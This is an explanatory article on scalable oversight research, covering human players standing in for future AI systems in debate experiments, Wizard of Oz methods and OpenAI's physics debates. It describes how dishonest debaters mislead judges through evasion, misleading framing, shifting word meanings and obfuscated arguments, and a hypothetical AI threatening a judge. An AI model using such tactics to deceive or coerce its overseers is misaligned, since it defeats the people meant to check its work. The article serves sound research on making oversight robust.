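# Human stand-ins for future AI systems as tests of oversight protocols

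## Why people are asked to play the part of AI systems

Scalable oversight research looks for ways to supervise AI systems that will still work when those systems become more capable than their supervisors. Developers train current systems partly on human judgement. People rate a system's outputs, and training makes the system more likely to produce outputs like the ones they rated highly. This works only while people can tell good work from bad. Researchers want to know what happens once people cannot, and which oversight protocols would still work, but the systems that worry them most do not exist yet.

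Researchers can get around this difficulty by having people stand in for the AI systems that don't exist yet. A person who knows more than the supervisor, called a human player here, plays the AI and is sometimes told to mislead the supervisor. The supervisor tries to find the right answer, and the experimenters, who already know it, count how often the supervisor succeeds.

### The oversight problem

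Suppose a layperson hires a physicist to answer a physics question. The layperson cannot check the physics, so they agree on a fee that rises with how good the answer looks. This works well enough on easy questions, where the layperson can recognise a bad answer. On hard questions, the fee rewards qualities the layperson can see, such as confidence, clear prose and agreement with what the layperson already believed. A wrong answer with those qualities earns more than a right answer full of caveats. Raising the fee does not help, because it only strengthens the incentive to make the answer look good.

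A human physicist has reasons to be honest, such as a reputation among colleagues, that an AI system trained on people's approval may lack. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, an essay written at OpenAI, Irving and Askell (2019) point out that such a system might have no notion of truth apart from the answers people rate best, so it could mislead people without intending to. They add that people's ratings go wrong because people have biases and lack specialist knowledge, and because some questions, such as how to design the best transit system, need more computation than a person can manage. In a 2018 talk in London, Askell gave the example of an AI system that controls a large set of industrial robots, where a person watching could not tell whether the robots were doing a good job overall.

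An oversight protocol is a set of rules that a less capable supervisor uses to check or reward the work of a more capable system. Even rewarding whatever looks good counts as a protocol, though a poor one. The judge is the person or model that decides which answer to accept.

The layperson could try cross-examination. In *consultancy*, experimenters assign a single player a right or wrong answer, and the player tries to convince a judge who asks questions. Researchers use it mainly as a comparison, because it shows how well a judge does with questions alone. If the experimenters assign right and wrong answers equally often, believing every player makes a judge right half the time, no better than tossing a coin.

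Or the layperson could hire a second physicist to contradict the first. In *debate*, two players argue for opposing answers and a judge chooses between them. The game is zero-sum, so each player gains by exposing the other's errors. A judge who could never have found a flaw alone may still recognise it once a player points it out. Irving and Askell hypothesise that optimal play in this game results in true and useful answers.

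In their example, one debater proposes a holiday in Alaska and the other proposes Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks, and the first has nothing to add and loses. The exchange follows one path through a large tree of possible arguments, and the debaters never mention the heat in Bali or the length of the flight. The judge can still learn something from the result about the arguments nobody made, provided that the debaters are good at the game, because a skilled debater who foresaw a stronger objection would have used it.

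Whether debate works depends on the judge. Irving and Askell expect debate to act as an amplifier. It would help a judge who can follow an argument, and who drops a mistaken view when someone exposes it, to reach answers beyond their unaided ability. But a judge who accepts whatever flatters a prejudice would end up worse off than before, because debaters would win by flattering it. This implies a threshold of judging ability above which debate helps and below which it harms. Irving and Askell call the threshold an intuition, and theory does not settle whether people are above or below it. Finding out requires an experiment with debaters who know more than the judge.

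### The Wizard of Oz method

Designers of computer systems faced a similar problem decades earlier, when they wanted to know how people would use a machine that nobody could yet build. They ran Wizard of Oz studies, in which a person produces the machine's behaviour, usually without the user knowing. The name comes from L. Frank Baum's 1900 novel, in which the wizard turns out to be a man working a contraption behind a screen.

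Pettersson and Wik (2014), in *Perspectives on Ozlab in the cloud*, trace the use of human stand-ins in computing back to 1971, when Erdmann and Neal tried out a self-service airline ticket machine with a human operator doing part of the machine's work. In 1975 Malhotra invited people to ask a "perfect" system management questions in ordinary English. The experimenter read the questions and wrote the replies, and few participants noticed.

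Gould, Conti and Hovanyecz (1983), in *Composing letters with a simulated listening typewriter*, used a human typist to simulate a machine that would turn speech into text on a screen, because speech recognition was not yet good enough to build one. Participants spoke into a microphone in front of a screen while the typist, in the next room, typed what they said. If a word was missing from a fixed dictionary, a row of X's appeared in its place. The researchers wanted to find out how much imperfection people would tolerate. They concluded that people would probably compose letters with such a machine at least as well as they did by the usual methods of handwriting and dictation. Murray, Arnott and colleagues cite that conclusion as their starting point in *Experiments with a Full-Speed Speech-Driven Word Processor*, and also used a concealed typist.

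The typist also limited the simulation's speed. Nobody types on an ordinary keyboard as fast as people talk, so the simulated machine was slower than a real speech recogniser might be. *Listening typewriter simulation studies* (1990), a partial replication, replaced the keyboard with a shorthand machine to remove that limit. It also varied whether participants knew they were using a simulation.

Kelley (1984), in *An Iterative Design Methodology for User-Friendly Natural Language Information Applications*, named the method the "OZ paradigm" and extended it by gradually replacing the human with software. The program was meant to let office workers manage a calendar in plain English. In the first round, no language software existed, so the experimenter simulated all of it. Kelley then wrote a first version of the program using the sentences people had typed. Fifteen more people used that version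 while the experimenter, in another room, secretly stepped in wherever it failed. The program's dictionaries grew after each session, and the interventions became rarer. Finally, six new participants used the program with no hidden help, and it handled between 86 and 97 per cent of their requests correctly, depending on how strictly one counts errors.

In the last round of his project, Kelley could remove the human and test whether the machine worked alone. Researchers who have people play a future AI system can't run that test until the system exists.

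### When a simulation is sound

By 1991 the method was common enough to need rules. Fraser and Gilbert (1991), in *Simulating speech systems*, reviewed it, sorted the existing simulations into types and proposed a general procedure. Their paper has been highly influential in the judgement of Porcheron, Fischer and Reeves (2020), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on the Wizards of Oz*. *Design by simulation*, a chapter of a 1997 handbook on spoken-language systems that cites the 1991 survey, sets out three conditions for a useful simulation:

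- A person must be able to imitate the system realistically. If the future machine will search large databases, an unaided wizard cannot keep up. Pettersson and Wik rule out fast action games for the same reason.
- The experimenters must be able to specify in detail how the future system will behave, and this includes its mistakes. A speech recogniser may get 95 per cent of words right. To copy it, the wizard would have to fail at random on one word in twenty, which the handbook calls almost impossible.
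- The illusion must hold. Experimenters pass the wizard's voice through a device that strips out its human intonation, or release typed text a line at a time so that nobody sees the rhythm of a typist.

The second condition is circular because it requires a specification, and designers often run the simulation to find out what the specification should be. The handbook's solution is to run the simulation in phases. In the first phase, the wizard acts with nearly full human ability. Designers then use the data from that phase to limit what the wizard may understand and say in the next.

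Evidence supports the third condition. *Effects of system voice quality on user utterances in speech dialogue systems* (Fraser and Gilbert, 1991) compared 100 human-to-human telephone enquiries about flights with 100 simulated ones. Nobody told the callers in the simulation what they were talking to, and they concluded that it was a computer. Their conversations differed significantly from the human ones, generally in ways that would make them easier for a computer to analyse. If people talk differently to what they take for a machine, a wizard whom they recognise as human will collect the wrong data.

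Secrecy is not always necessary, though. Pettersson and Wik describe a 1993 study of a simulated software assistant called Turvy. Users knew that a person was playing Turvy, but they still spoke more curtly to it than to the other experimenter in the room, and referred to Turvy and the person playing it as two separate beings.

Researchers have found the conditions hard to meet and have seldom reported whether they met them. Schlögl, Doherty and Luz (2014), in *Wizard of Oz Experimentation for Language Technology Applications*, interviewed 20 people who had run such studies. Nine said delays on the wizard's side were a problem, and seven said the same of the work of hiding the wizard. Others had struggled to keep the wizard's behaviour consistent or to fake poor performance.

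Riek (2012) reviewed 54 Wizard of Oz experiments with robots, published between 2001 and 2011. In 90.7 per cent of them, the researchers limited what the person controlling the robot (the "wizard") could make it say or do, but only 11 per cent limited what the wizard could recognise. Participants in most of these studies therefore met a robot with limited speech or actions that could understand them as well as a person does. Only 3.7 per cent of the studies reported measuring the wizard's errors, and 5.4 per cent reported that the wizard had trained beforehand. Without this information, readers cannot tell how closely the wizard resembled the machine, and the same uncertainty applies to any experiment in which a person plays an AI system. Riek proposed a checklist of details for future papers to report, including how many wizards took part, whether they knew the hypothesis and how the experimenters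 controlled for the wizards' mistakes.

### People in place of AI debaters

Irving and Askell applied the method to oversight. They were interested in debates between two AI systems with a human judge, and proposed replacing both AI debaters with people. They called this a variant of the Wizard of Oz technique and noted that, unlike in the usual version, the replacement would not be secret.

Telling participants that a person is playing the AI system does less harm in a debate experiment than it would have done in the dictation study by Gould and colleagues. They were studying how people behave towards a machine, so they needed participants to believe they were using one. A debate experiment doesn't depend on that belief, because it tests whether the judge picks the right answer, and the judge knows from the start that one of the two debaters is lying. Some risk remains, since a judge might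 trust or doubt an AI system more than a person who makes the same argument.

The main reason for the proposal was that AI systems in 2019 were far from able to debate in natural language. Researchers had tested debate only on toy problems, but Irving and Askell suspected that problems on the human side might appear only in realistic discussion, especially of questions that involve values. Language models have since learned to argue in fluent prose, and later experiments used them as debaters.

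Other reasons are less dated. Training methods change from year to year but human judges change little, so knowledge about judges should stay useful longer than any particular algorithm. Experimenters can also intervene more freely than social scientists usually do, by training judges or excluding people who judge badly. Irving and Askell hoped to find or train "superjudges" in this way, following Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting. That research found that some amateurs predict world events better than many professionals, and that brief training improves ordinary forecasters for a year or more. Irving and Askell could not rule out that training an advanced system would take millions of short human judgements, so it is important to know whether ordinary people are good enough judges. Finding that a protocol fails would also be useful, because it would leave time to try a different one.

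Their experiment asks whether the winning strategy is honest for a given task and judge. If experimenters pick debaters at random, honesty may win only because untrained people lie badly, and a more practised debater might lie successfully. The experiment therefore has an inner part, in which the debaters become good at the game, and an outer part, which measures the judge and makes sense only once the debaters are skilled.

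The task has to meet a list of requirements, several of which conflict. The experimenters must know the true answer, yet a false one must be plausible. The debaters must know more than the judge, but the judge must still be able to check something, which rules out a debate about a coin toss that only the debaters saw. The full proof of the right answer must be too long to fit into the debate, or one side could write it out. There should be no "tells", such as a tone of voice or a pause while the liar thinks, because an AI system would not give itself away like that. The experimenters also need enough questions, judges and debaters for sound statistics. Ideally, the questions are realistic and some touch on known human biases.

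Irving and Askell tried two kinds of task informally. In the first, two debaters saw a picture of a cat or a dog while the judge saw a blank screen. The debaters drew rectangles on the screen and described what was in them, and one of them lied. At the end, each could reveal a single pixel, which was the only move that could not be a lie. The honest debater usually won by narrowing the disagreement to smaller and smaller regions until one pixel could settle it. But Irving and Askell did not trust the result, because a judge could ruin the game by giving each debater 15 seconds to name as many details of the picture as possible. This is easy for a person describing a real picture and hard for a person inventing one, but a machine might invent details just as quickly as it could describe them.

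In the second kind of task, experts in theoretical computer science debated before a lay judge. In one debate, the layperson who sat through the whole exchange picked the liar because they had misunderstood the question in a simple way that the honest debater never noticed. For the next debate, the organisers let the judge interrupt with questions and allowed each side one truthful quotation from Wikipedia. The question, how fast a quantum computer can solve a certain class of logic problems, had no proven answer, so the "true" side was the one that both debaters believed. This time every judge chose correctly, including several who only read the transcript. Irving and Askell warn against treating either transcript as data, but the two debates do suggest that small changes in the rules can decide the outcome. OpenAI later explored this point in a longer series of debates on physics questions.

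### A stand-in for something stronger

Openness is a minor departure from the classic method. A larger one is the direction in which the stand-in has to pretend. A wizard usually imitates a machine that is weaker than a person, and so has to hold back. Gould and colleagues' typist, for example, understood words that then appeared on the screen as X's. Pettersson and Wik write that a wizard must not perform better than the intended system, and they describe a teacher in the wizard's role who began to chat with the test subject too much like a human. The experiment was then simulating a different machine from the planned one. Experimenters can enforce restraint with a word list or a script.

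A human player has to imitate a system that is more capable than people, and a script can't give the player abilities they lack. Malhotra's "perfect" system and the first round of Kelley's study went beyond the computers of their time, but the person playing the system needed only an ordinary understanding of English, which they already had.

A person who plays a superhuman AI meets the conditions in *Design by simulation* poorly, because human limits rule out a realistic imitation and nobody can specify how a system that reasons better than its makers will argue. Irving and Askell deliberately gave up the illusion. Their design can reproduce only a gap between player and judge. The experimenters cannot raise the player above human level, so they put the judge at a disadvantage. They can create an information gap by hiding material from the judge, as with the picture of the dog, or a skill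 gap by pairing an expert with a layperson. The question of transfer is whether results from a gap between two people hold for the gap between a person and a much stronger machine.

A stand-in can also replace the human overseer. *The Oz of Wizard* (Steinfeld, Jenkins and Scassellati, 2009) proposed this for robotics, reversing the usual method by simulating the human to study the robot. Its example was testing a robot hand over thousands of handshakes, which would be expensive and possibly dangerous with real people. The drawback is that any error in the simulated human carries over into the result. In oversight research, a weaker model can similarly take the human's place, under the supervision rules that a person would follow.

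Another design, *sandwiching*, uses a real model. Novices supervise it on a task that it does better than they do, but experts can still check the work. The table compares these designs.

| Set-up | Who is replaced | What supplies the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| A person plays the AI | The future AI system, by a human player who has usually seen material that the judge has not | The hidden material, such as a picture or a text |
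| A novice supervises a real model | The future overseer whom AI has outgrown, by a novice | Experts, who stay out of the supervision and score the outcome |
| An expert faces a novice | Both sides: an expert stands in for the AI, a novice for its overseer | A settled answer in the expert's field, or one on which the experts agree |
| A weak model plays the human overseer | The human overseer, by a model weaker than the one under supervision | An answer key that neither model sees during the test |

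## What a success or a failure with human players proves

In 2021 Daniel Filan, who hosts the AI safety podcast AXRP, asked Beth Barnes how much we learn about real AI systems when a person playing the dishonest AI in a debate finds a way to win, or fails to. Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, had run debates with human players. People who knew physics well argued over physics problems, and the judges were workers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, who knew little physics.

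As Filan understood the method, researchers write a set of rules and people try to win dishonestly under them. If people can do it, he said, an AI system definitely could. But if they can't, he asked, how would anyone know that the rules are good enough for training powerful AI systems?

Barnes answered that this was very hard and that she didn't expect strong assurance. She hoped researchers could do somewhat better than reporting that people had tried to break the rules and failed, perhaps by finding principled reasons why parts of the rules exclude whole classes of strategy. Even then, she expected their conclusion to be closer to "we can't do any better" than to a finding that the protocol deserves trust.

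A protocol is safe only if no strategy available to the AI lets the dishonest side win. One winning strategy is therefore enough to show that the protocol is unsafe, but no number of failed attempts can prove it safe. A strategy that wins with human players counts against the protocol only if it would also work for an AI system under the real protocol, and an experiment with people can't show this without further assumptions.

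### From a human win to an AI win

A dishonest strategy that works repeatedly is a worrying result. A single lost debate doesn't show that the protocol has failed, since any judge makes occasional mistakes. Barnes counted forced draws as well as wins, because a protocol is unusable if the dishonest side can always prevent a decision.

Written out in full, the argument from a human win to an AI win runs as follows:

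1. A dishonest human player repeatedly beat an honest human opponent with some strategy, in front of a human judge.
2. An AI system has every strategy that the human player had.
3. The judge in the real protocol would react to the strategy as the judge in the experiment did.
4. The honest side gains no more from the AI's added ability than the dishonest side does.
5. So a dishonest AI system could win with the same strategy.

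The experiment establishes only the opening line. The three assumptions that follow are usually left unstated, and each can be false.

A system more capable than people may not have every strategy that people have, because the rules of a protocol can take options away from a machine that they can't take away from a person. For example, developers can save a copy of an AI debater partway through a debate and question the copy later, which stops the debater from changing what an ambiguous word meant once the argument has moved on. Nobody can do this to a human player, so a human player's win by shifting a word's meaning is poor evidence about a protocol that includes such questioning. For persuasion in general, it still looks safe to assume that a more capable system has every strategy that people have, given the results covered in Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including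 Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (2026).

Barnes made a similar point about political debate. She used to think its dismal quality counted against debate as an oversight protocol, but later decided it was weak evidence, because people have hardly tried to design debates that favour the truth. A trick that works in a televised debate may depend on rules that researchers would not choose.

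The judge may also change between the experiment and the real protocol. Training could require far more decisions than people can make, so Barnes expected developers to train a model to imitate human judges and let it score most of the debates. They would have to keep updating this model as the debaters improved. A trick that exploits a Mechanical Turk worker's tiredness or impatience might not work on the model, but the model could have weaknesses that no human judge shares. Developers could also select better human judges, as Irving and Askell hoped to do with their "superjudges".

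The assumption about added ability is the easiest to overlook, because people tend to picture a stronger liar and forget that the honest debater would be stronger too. A more perceptive honest debater would probably have cleared up the misunderstanding that led Irving and Askell's lay judge to choose the liar, so that failure might disappear if both debaters became more capable. A failure in which the honest debater saw the trick, explained it clearly and still lost is much more troubling, because there is less that extra ability could fix.

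Experimenters can therefore learn a good deal from how the honest player lost a debate. They can repeat the debate with a better-informed honest player or a more careful judge and see whether the winning strategy still works. If it works after both changes, that is much stronger evidence than the original result alone that it would also work for an AI system.

When a dishonest player found a winning trick, Barnes's team changed the rules to block it and ran more debates. Some problems went away, but others remained after every change the team could think of. Barnes thought separating the shallow problems from the deep ones mattered more than the particular rules.

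Barnes didn't expect developers to train AI systems with debate. She thought they would more likely use something closer to *iterated distillation and amplification*, in which a person answers a hard question by handing parts of it to a model, and developers then train a new model to imitate the person and the model working together. Debate is much easier to test with people because it needs only two debaters and a judge. Barnes believed that a winning dishonest strategy in debate would correspond to a problem in the other method. This is a further assumption, but if it holds, a failure with human players can be evidence about protocols that nobody tested.

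### Sixty debates without a dishonest win

Suppose the researchers run 60 debates and the honest player wins every one. How often might the dishonest player still win in the long run?

Call the dishonest player's true chance of winning *p*. The probability of seeing no dishonest wins in *n* independent debates is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on *p* is the value at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

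(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

When *n* is large, the solution is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 60 debates, this approximation gives 5 per cent, and the exact answer is 4.9 per cent. So even if the liar loses all 60 debates, the protocol could still let the liar win about one time in twenty. Lowering the bound to 1 per cent takes about 300 debates without a dishonest win, and lowering it to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000. If the liar wins one of the 60 debates, the bound rises to nearly 8 per cent.

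Few experiments with expert human players are that large. Irving has since written that later oversight experiments were underpowered in various ways and so couldn't detect obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments that reach a false conclusion through a flaw neither debater can locate. A small sample is only one reason an experiment can lack power. If the questions are too easy to allow such an argument, running more debates on them won't help.

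The calculation also assumes that the debates are independent, and they often aren't. Sixty debates might come from six dishonest players who take part in ten each. If the ability to break the protocol depends on the player, the researchers have really tested only six people. Even if all six fail, the results are compatible with as many as 39 per cent of similar players being able to break it. The same problem arises if the 60 debates reuse ten questions and only some questions allow a winning lie. Even if every lie fails, the results are compatible with a quarter of similar questions allowing one.

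Even with perfect independence, the bound applies only to the population that the experimenters sampled. If they recruited students for an afternoon, they have estimated how often students win dishonestly in that time. The bound does not cover AI systems or professional fraudsters with a month to practise.

Training widens this gap because it selects for whatever wins. Suppose that one dishonest approach in a thousand would reliably fool the judge. Sixty random attempts would miss all such approaches 94 per cent of the time. Ten thousand attempts would find one about ten times on average, and training would then make the system use it more often. A low rate measured among people who chose their approach more or less at random therefore can't predict how often the judge would be fooled by a system that has learned which approach to choose.

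Barnes recognised this difficulty in her own work. She suspected debaters could learn to produce obfuscated arguments, but said that if people failed to produce them, this might not be very convincing evidence against it, because people don't usually think that way and might become good at it if they trained for debate.

Researchers can make a success more informative by making the attack stronger. Irving and Askell's design requires debaters to become skilled before anyone measures the judge. Researchers can also pay players well for dishonest wins, let them share tricks, and report the best liar's results as well as the average. They would have to retest that liar on new questions, since the top scorer may have been lucky. These steps don't turn a person into a superhuman debater, but 60 honest wins against practised liars who have studied the judge are stronger evidence than 60 against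 volunteers who have just learned the rules.

### Reasons that cover untried strategies

Testing a sample of players can't reveal strategies that none of them thought of, but a principled argument may cover those strategies. Barnes gave Filan the example of two physicists who argue before a judge who knows no physics, each insisting that the other has made a mistake. The judge has no good way to decide which alleged mistake to examine. The debaters do know which one is real, so Barnes's team let them choose where the debate should go next, and deducted a small part of their score for choosing.

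Suppose a debater gains 10 points for exposing a mistake and loses one point for each choice. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is might need four choices to bring the debate down to a simple, obviously false statement, for a net gain of 6 points. A dishonest debater who attacks a correct argument can keep making choices, but none of them leads to a mistake that would earn the points back. This reasoning doesn't depend on the dishonest debater's wording or skill, so if it holds, it also covers evasions that no human player has tried.

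A proof about debate can exclude a class of strategies only under its assumptions. One assumption is that the honest debater knows where the mistake is, which an obfuscated argument prevents. Another is that the judge will recognise the false statement at the end. Barnes noted that the original formal proof for debate assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, which no real system has. An attacker can look for a strategy that violates such assumptions.

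Barnes thought that researchers could prove things about the structure of the game but would still have to ask whether judges make the right decision once the rules have given them everything they need to make it. Experiments with human players are better suited to answering this question than to predicting what an AI debater will say. Although the players are stand-ins, the judges can be the same sort of people who would judge real debates, and experimenters can show them the short, simple disputes that, according to the proof, they will face.

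One hazard is that a judge may understand the question but stop following the rules. Barnes said that her team had assumed judges would follow their instructions. She and another researcher, Evan Hubinger, had discussed a deliberately silly case in which a debater ignores the subject and threatens the judge with horrible suffering unless they choose its answer. The threat would sound absurd from a human player in a paid experiment, but a judge might take it more seriously from an AI system much more powerful than any person. Barnes suggested testing this directly by asking people to follow instructions while something tries to talk them out of it.

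In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Hilton, Marie_DB and colleagues (2025) set out more fully what the principled case needs, presenting the view of the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for its intended use. Hilton and colleagues argue that debate could solve *outer alignment*, the problem of making training reward what developers actually want, if there were also guarantees that training explores the possible strategies well enough, a solution to obfuscated arguments, and good human input. Experiments with people can help measure the quality of human input and may turn up obfuscated arguments, but they can't provide the guarantees about exploration, because those concern the training of a particular AI system.

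### When both sides are equally strong

Another reason Barnes had for hope is that debate gives both sides equal ability however capable the AI becomes, ideally by using two copies of one model. The judge therefore never has to face a superhuman liar without an equally capable debater on the other side. If people don't favour the truth even slightly when the debaters are perfectly matched, she told Filan, "it seems like we're kind of screwed overall". This is what first interested her in debate, which she saw as a reasonable picture of the best anyone can expect to do.

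If this defence is sound, it matters less that human players are weaker than the AI systems they represent. Experimenters can pair two people of equal skill and measure the advantage of arguing for the truth by how far the honest side's win rate exceeds 50%. Consultancy has no comparable defence, because a stronger player faces the same judge with no opponent to expose a lie.

Even if the honest side wins most debates, though, training could still reward lying on some questions. Suppose the honest side wins 55 per cent of debates. It might have a 55 per cent chance on every question, in which case training would reward honesty everywhere. Or it might always win on 55 per cent of the questions and always lose on the rest, in which case a system that could tell the two groups apart would learn to lie on the second group. Experimenters have to repeat each question with different players and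 judges to find out which case they are in.

A more basic objection is that the honest debater's edge may shrink, or turn into a disadvantage, as both debaters grow stronger. A liar can choose among many false arguments, while the honest debater has to defend the truth. Suppose a liar can think of ten arguments, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of surviving the honest debater's reply and fooling the judge. The chance that at least one would work is about 10 per cent. For a stronger liar who can think of a hundred, it is 63 per cent, and a liar who can also tell which argument would work can fool the judge more often than not. But the honest debater has grown stronger too, and if better replies cut each argument's chance to 0.1 per cent, the total falls back to about 10 per cent. Even if the debaters are equally strong, either effect could be larger.

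Two equally capable debaters can still face tasks of unequal difficulty. Barnes imagined a debater who claims that RSA-2048, an enormous number with two very large prime factors, is prime, and who points out that the opponent can't name any factors. The opponent is just as capable, but neither of them can find the factors. Filan objected that a quick test can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors, so this lie should fail. Barnes agreed that the example was weak but still worried that a debater may be sure the other side's argument contains a flaw and lack the computing power to find it.

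Competitive debating offers some evidence about how practice changes a contest between equals. Barnes described American policy debate, a school and university format in which debaters talk extremely fast and use elaborate strategies. Some teams stop arguing that their answer is true and argue instead that the judges are morally obliged to vote for them. She recalled one team that argued that students would benefit if policy debate became more fun. Practice moved some debates away from the question, and competition between well-matched opponents did not prevent this. The example is only suggestive, since the format was not designed to find true answers.

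Nobody can yet measure the edge for superhuman debaters, so people's expectations depend heavily on how hard they think the wider problem is. Those expectations differ widely. gustaf (2026) records in *Transcript* that, at a conference in August 2026, the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky told Irving he expected aligning superhuman systems to be beyond current human institutions. Irving signalled strong disagreement.

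Human players can at least show how the honest side's chance of winning changes with skill within the human range. Researchers could keep the questions and judges fixed and raise the skill of both debaters together, from a pair of first-year students to a pair of professors. If the honest side won more often as the pairs improved, the equal-strength defence would gain some support, although debaters more skilled than any professor might still find a lie that wins. If the honest side won less often, anyone who relied on the defence would have to explain why the trend should reverse with machine debaters.

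## OpenAI's debates between people on physics questions

The debates that Barnes described to Filan began at OpenAI in the second half of 2019 and continued into 2020. The team was looking for rules that would let a person who knows little physics reliably get the right answer from two people who know a lot, one of whom is lying. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, covers the first six months. By the end of 2020 the team had rules against most of the dishonest debaters' tricks, but one remained that theorists are still working on.

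### The questions and the target

The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need a firm grasp of concepts but little calculation. In one, the reader must say what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The level stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight in water and the air weighs almost nothing.

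One debater defended the correct answer and had to be honest, while the other defended a clearly worse answer and could mislead. The judge had at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. The team wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90 per cent of the time.

The team had also tried creating an information gap, with questions about a text that the debaters could read in full and the judge could see only in short quotations. It settled on physics, which creates a skill gap instead, because the concepts themselves confuse the judge and a useful protocol would have to cope with that.

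Suitable questions were hard to find. They had to be ones that careful judges often got wrong and that no single insight could settle, and the debaters had to understand why the answer was right. A question about slinkies was unsuitable because videos show what a slinky does, but nobody on the team could explain it convincingly. The team dropped other questions when someone building the dishonest case noticed that the wording allowed a second answer. They later added a "question-definer", who knew no more physics than the judge and told the debaters what the wording meant without seeing the debate.

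### Why the team gave up large samples

The original, more conventional plan was for debaters to take turns writing statements of up to 350 characters, and for many Mechanical Turk workers to read each transcript and vote. The team would then compare the workers' accuracy with that of judges who had seen only the question and that of judges who had read a single explanation of either the right or the wrong answer.

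The workers hurried, even after the team screened for able ones. But clever, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate still didn't choose reliably. The team concluded that the rules were at fault. It also concluded that measuring a small improvement over a baseline would be a waste of effort, because a protocol for training AI systems must give honesty a large and systematic advantage.

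A high target also means that a few debates can show that a set of rules falls short. If judges chose correctly 90 per cent of the time, they would make five or more wrong choices in only about one in 600 sets of ten debates. The team therefore began running debates mostly among themselves and with a few contractors. They wrote down what went wrong, designed a rule against it and started again. They planned to bring in harder questions, outside attackers and a bounty once the rules stopped failing.

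The people who designed the rules also played under them, and the rules kept changing, so nobody can pool the debates into one failure rate. The team also looked for questions on which debate should have worked but didn't, which makes failures more common than they would be in a random sample. These limitations do little to weaken the evidence that a dishonest strategy exists, but they make it much harder to show that a new rule fixes the problem.

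When the team later recruited judges through Positly, another source of online workers, quality was again poor. The team then accepted only people who answered all five questions on a critical-reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. These criteria select for careful people who know little physics, so inattention is a less likely explanation when a debate fails.

### Evasion and framing

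In the early debates, the dishonest player often avoided the question. In one debate about an iceberg, the honest player asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied from place to place. The dishonest player understood the question but stalled by asking what "varying" meant, and added a new question to take control of the exchange. Judges struggled to track which objections a debater had answered.

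The team replaced free exchange with rounds. In each round, a debater supports a position with two to four claims, in at most 250 characters, and then has another 250 characters to object to the other side's argument. Each debater concedes or challenges each objection. One of the challenged objections becomes the subject of the next round, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate. As a precaution, the team let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue.

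Dishonest players could also win by controlling how the judge thought about the problem. They would break it down in a misleading way, then make claims that were each true but together led to the wrong answer. Honest players seemed to do worse when they spent the debate attacking such a case than when they built a case for their own answer. So the team made the rules symmetrical. Both debaters write at the same time, and each builds a case and attacks the other's.

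Limiting each round to a single claim made it harder to deal with misleading combinations of true claims, because an honest debater who could challenge only one claim had no false claim to pick. According to Barnes and Christiano's December 2020 report, *Debate update*, the team therefore added a question to each round about which answer was better, given everything claimed in that round. The honest debater could make this question the subject of the next round and explain there why the claims were misleading when taken together.

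Debaters also needed a way to express doubt, but scoring their stated probabilities could reward overconfidence. Suppose the honest debater correctly says a claim is 98 per cent likely, and the dishonest one says 99.99 per cent. If the higher figure wins whenever the claim turns out true, the dishonest debater wins 98 times in 100. The team switched to a score based on how strongly the outcome favours one debater's figure over the other's. On a logarithmic scale, the dishonest debater still gains a little in each of those 98 cases, but loses over 250 times as much in each of the other two.

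### A phrase that changes its meaning

With only 250 characters, debaters could seldom define their terms, and dishonest players exploited this. In the team's main example, an iceberg with an air bubble inside it floats in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argues that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over.

The trick is easier to see with invented numbers. Suppose the ice weighs 900 kilograms and has a 300-litre air bubble below the waterline. It must displace 900 litres of water to float, so the part below the waterline is 600 litres of ice and 300 litres of air. When the air escapes, water fills the hole and the ice sinks until 900 litres of it are below the waterline.

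"The iceberg's displacement" can mean the space taken up by the ice and air together, which stays at 900 litres, or by the ice alone, which grows from 600 litres to 900. The tub doesn't overflow in either case, because the extra 300 litres of ice are offset by 300 litres of water moving into the space that the air left.

The argument fails under either meaning, but at a different step for each. If the honest debater denies that displacement increased, the liar says the phrase meant the ice alone. If the honest debater denies that the water spills over, the liar says it meant the ice and air together. The honest debater can try to explain the switch, but Barnes and colleagues found that this didn't work reliably within the character limit. The judge can't simply punish vague statements, because honest debaters also have to be vague when space is short. Displacement is also easier to understand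 than many concepts an advanced AI system might use.

### Cross-examining an earlier copy

The team responded with cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of their opponent saved at the moment the opponent made a statement. The debater can then quote the copy's answers to the judge.

In the iceberg debate, the honest debater would ask the copy whether "displacement" includes the air. If the copy says it means only the ice, the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If it says the air counts, the honest debater attacks the claim that displacement increased. The copy can't choose the more convenient meaning because it doesn't know which step is under attack. Inconsistent answers don't help the dishonest debater, because the honest debater can repeat the question about ten times and show the judge a contradiction. If the copy refuses to answer, the honest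 debater can quote the refusal.

Nobody can return a person to an earlier state of mind, so the team proposed two substitutes.

In *good-faith backtracking*, if a debater gets an answer they didn't expect, both players return to the round in which the opponent made the original statement. The opponent fixes its meaning, and play continues from there. When a debate runs to the end without backtracking, each side has correctly predicted the other's answers, which has the same effect as both committing themselves at the start. But a losing player could backtrack forever, so the method assumes that players won't abuse it. It also assumes that they talk enough beforehand for each to know nearly everything the other knows.

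Barnes and colleagues thought it reasonable to assume good faith where they already believed that real copying would produce the desired behaviour in an AI system. The experiment can therefore test how a debate goes once both sides have settled what they mean, but not whether a determined liar could get around cross-examination, because the dishonest debaters agreed not to try.

*Teams of two* uses a partner in place of a copy. Each debater's partner leaves the room, and the debaters write notes, hidden from the judge, on what they mean. If one debater suspects the opponent of changing a meaning, the opponent's partner comes in, reads the debate only up to the original statement and answers the same question the opponent did. The suspicious debater's partner then reads the whole debate and both answers, and guesses which answer came from the newcomer. A correct guess wins the debate. This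 should work because an answer adapted to later parts of the debate will look different from one given without knowledge of them.

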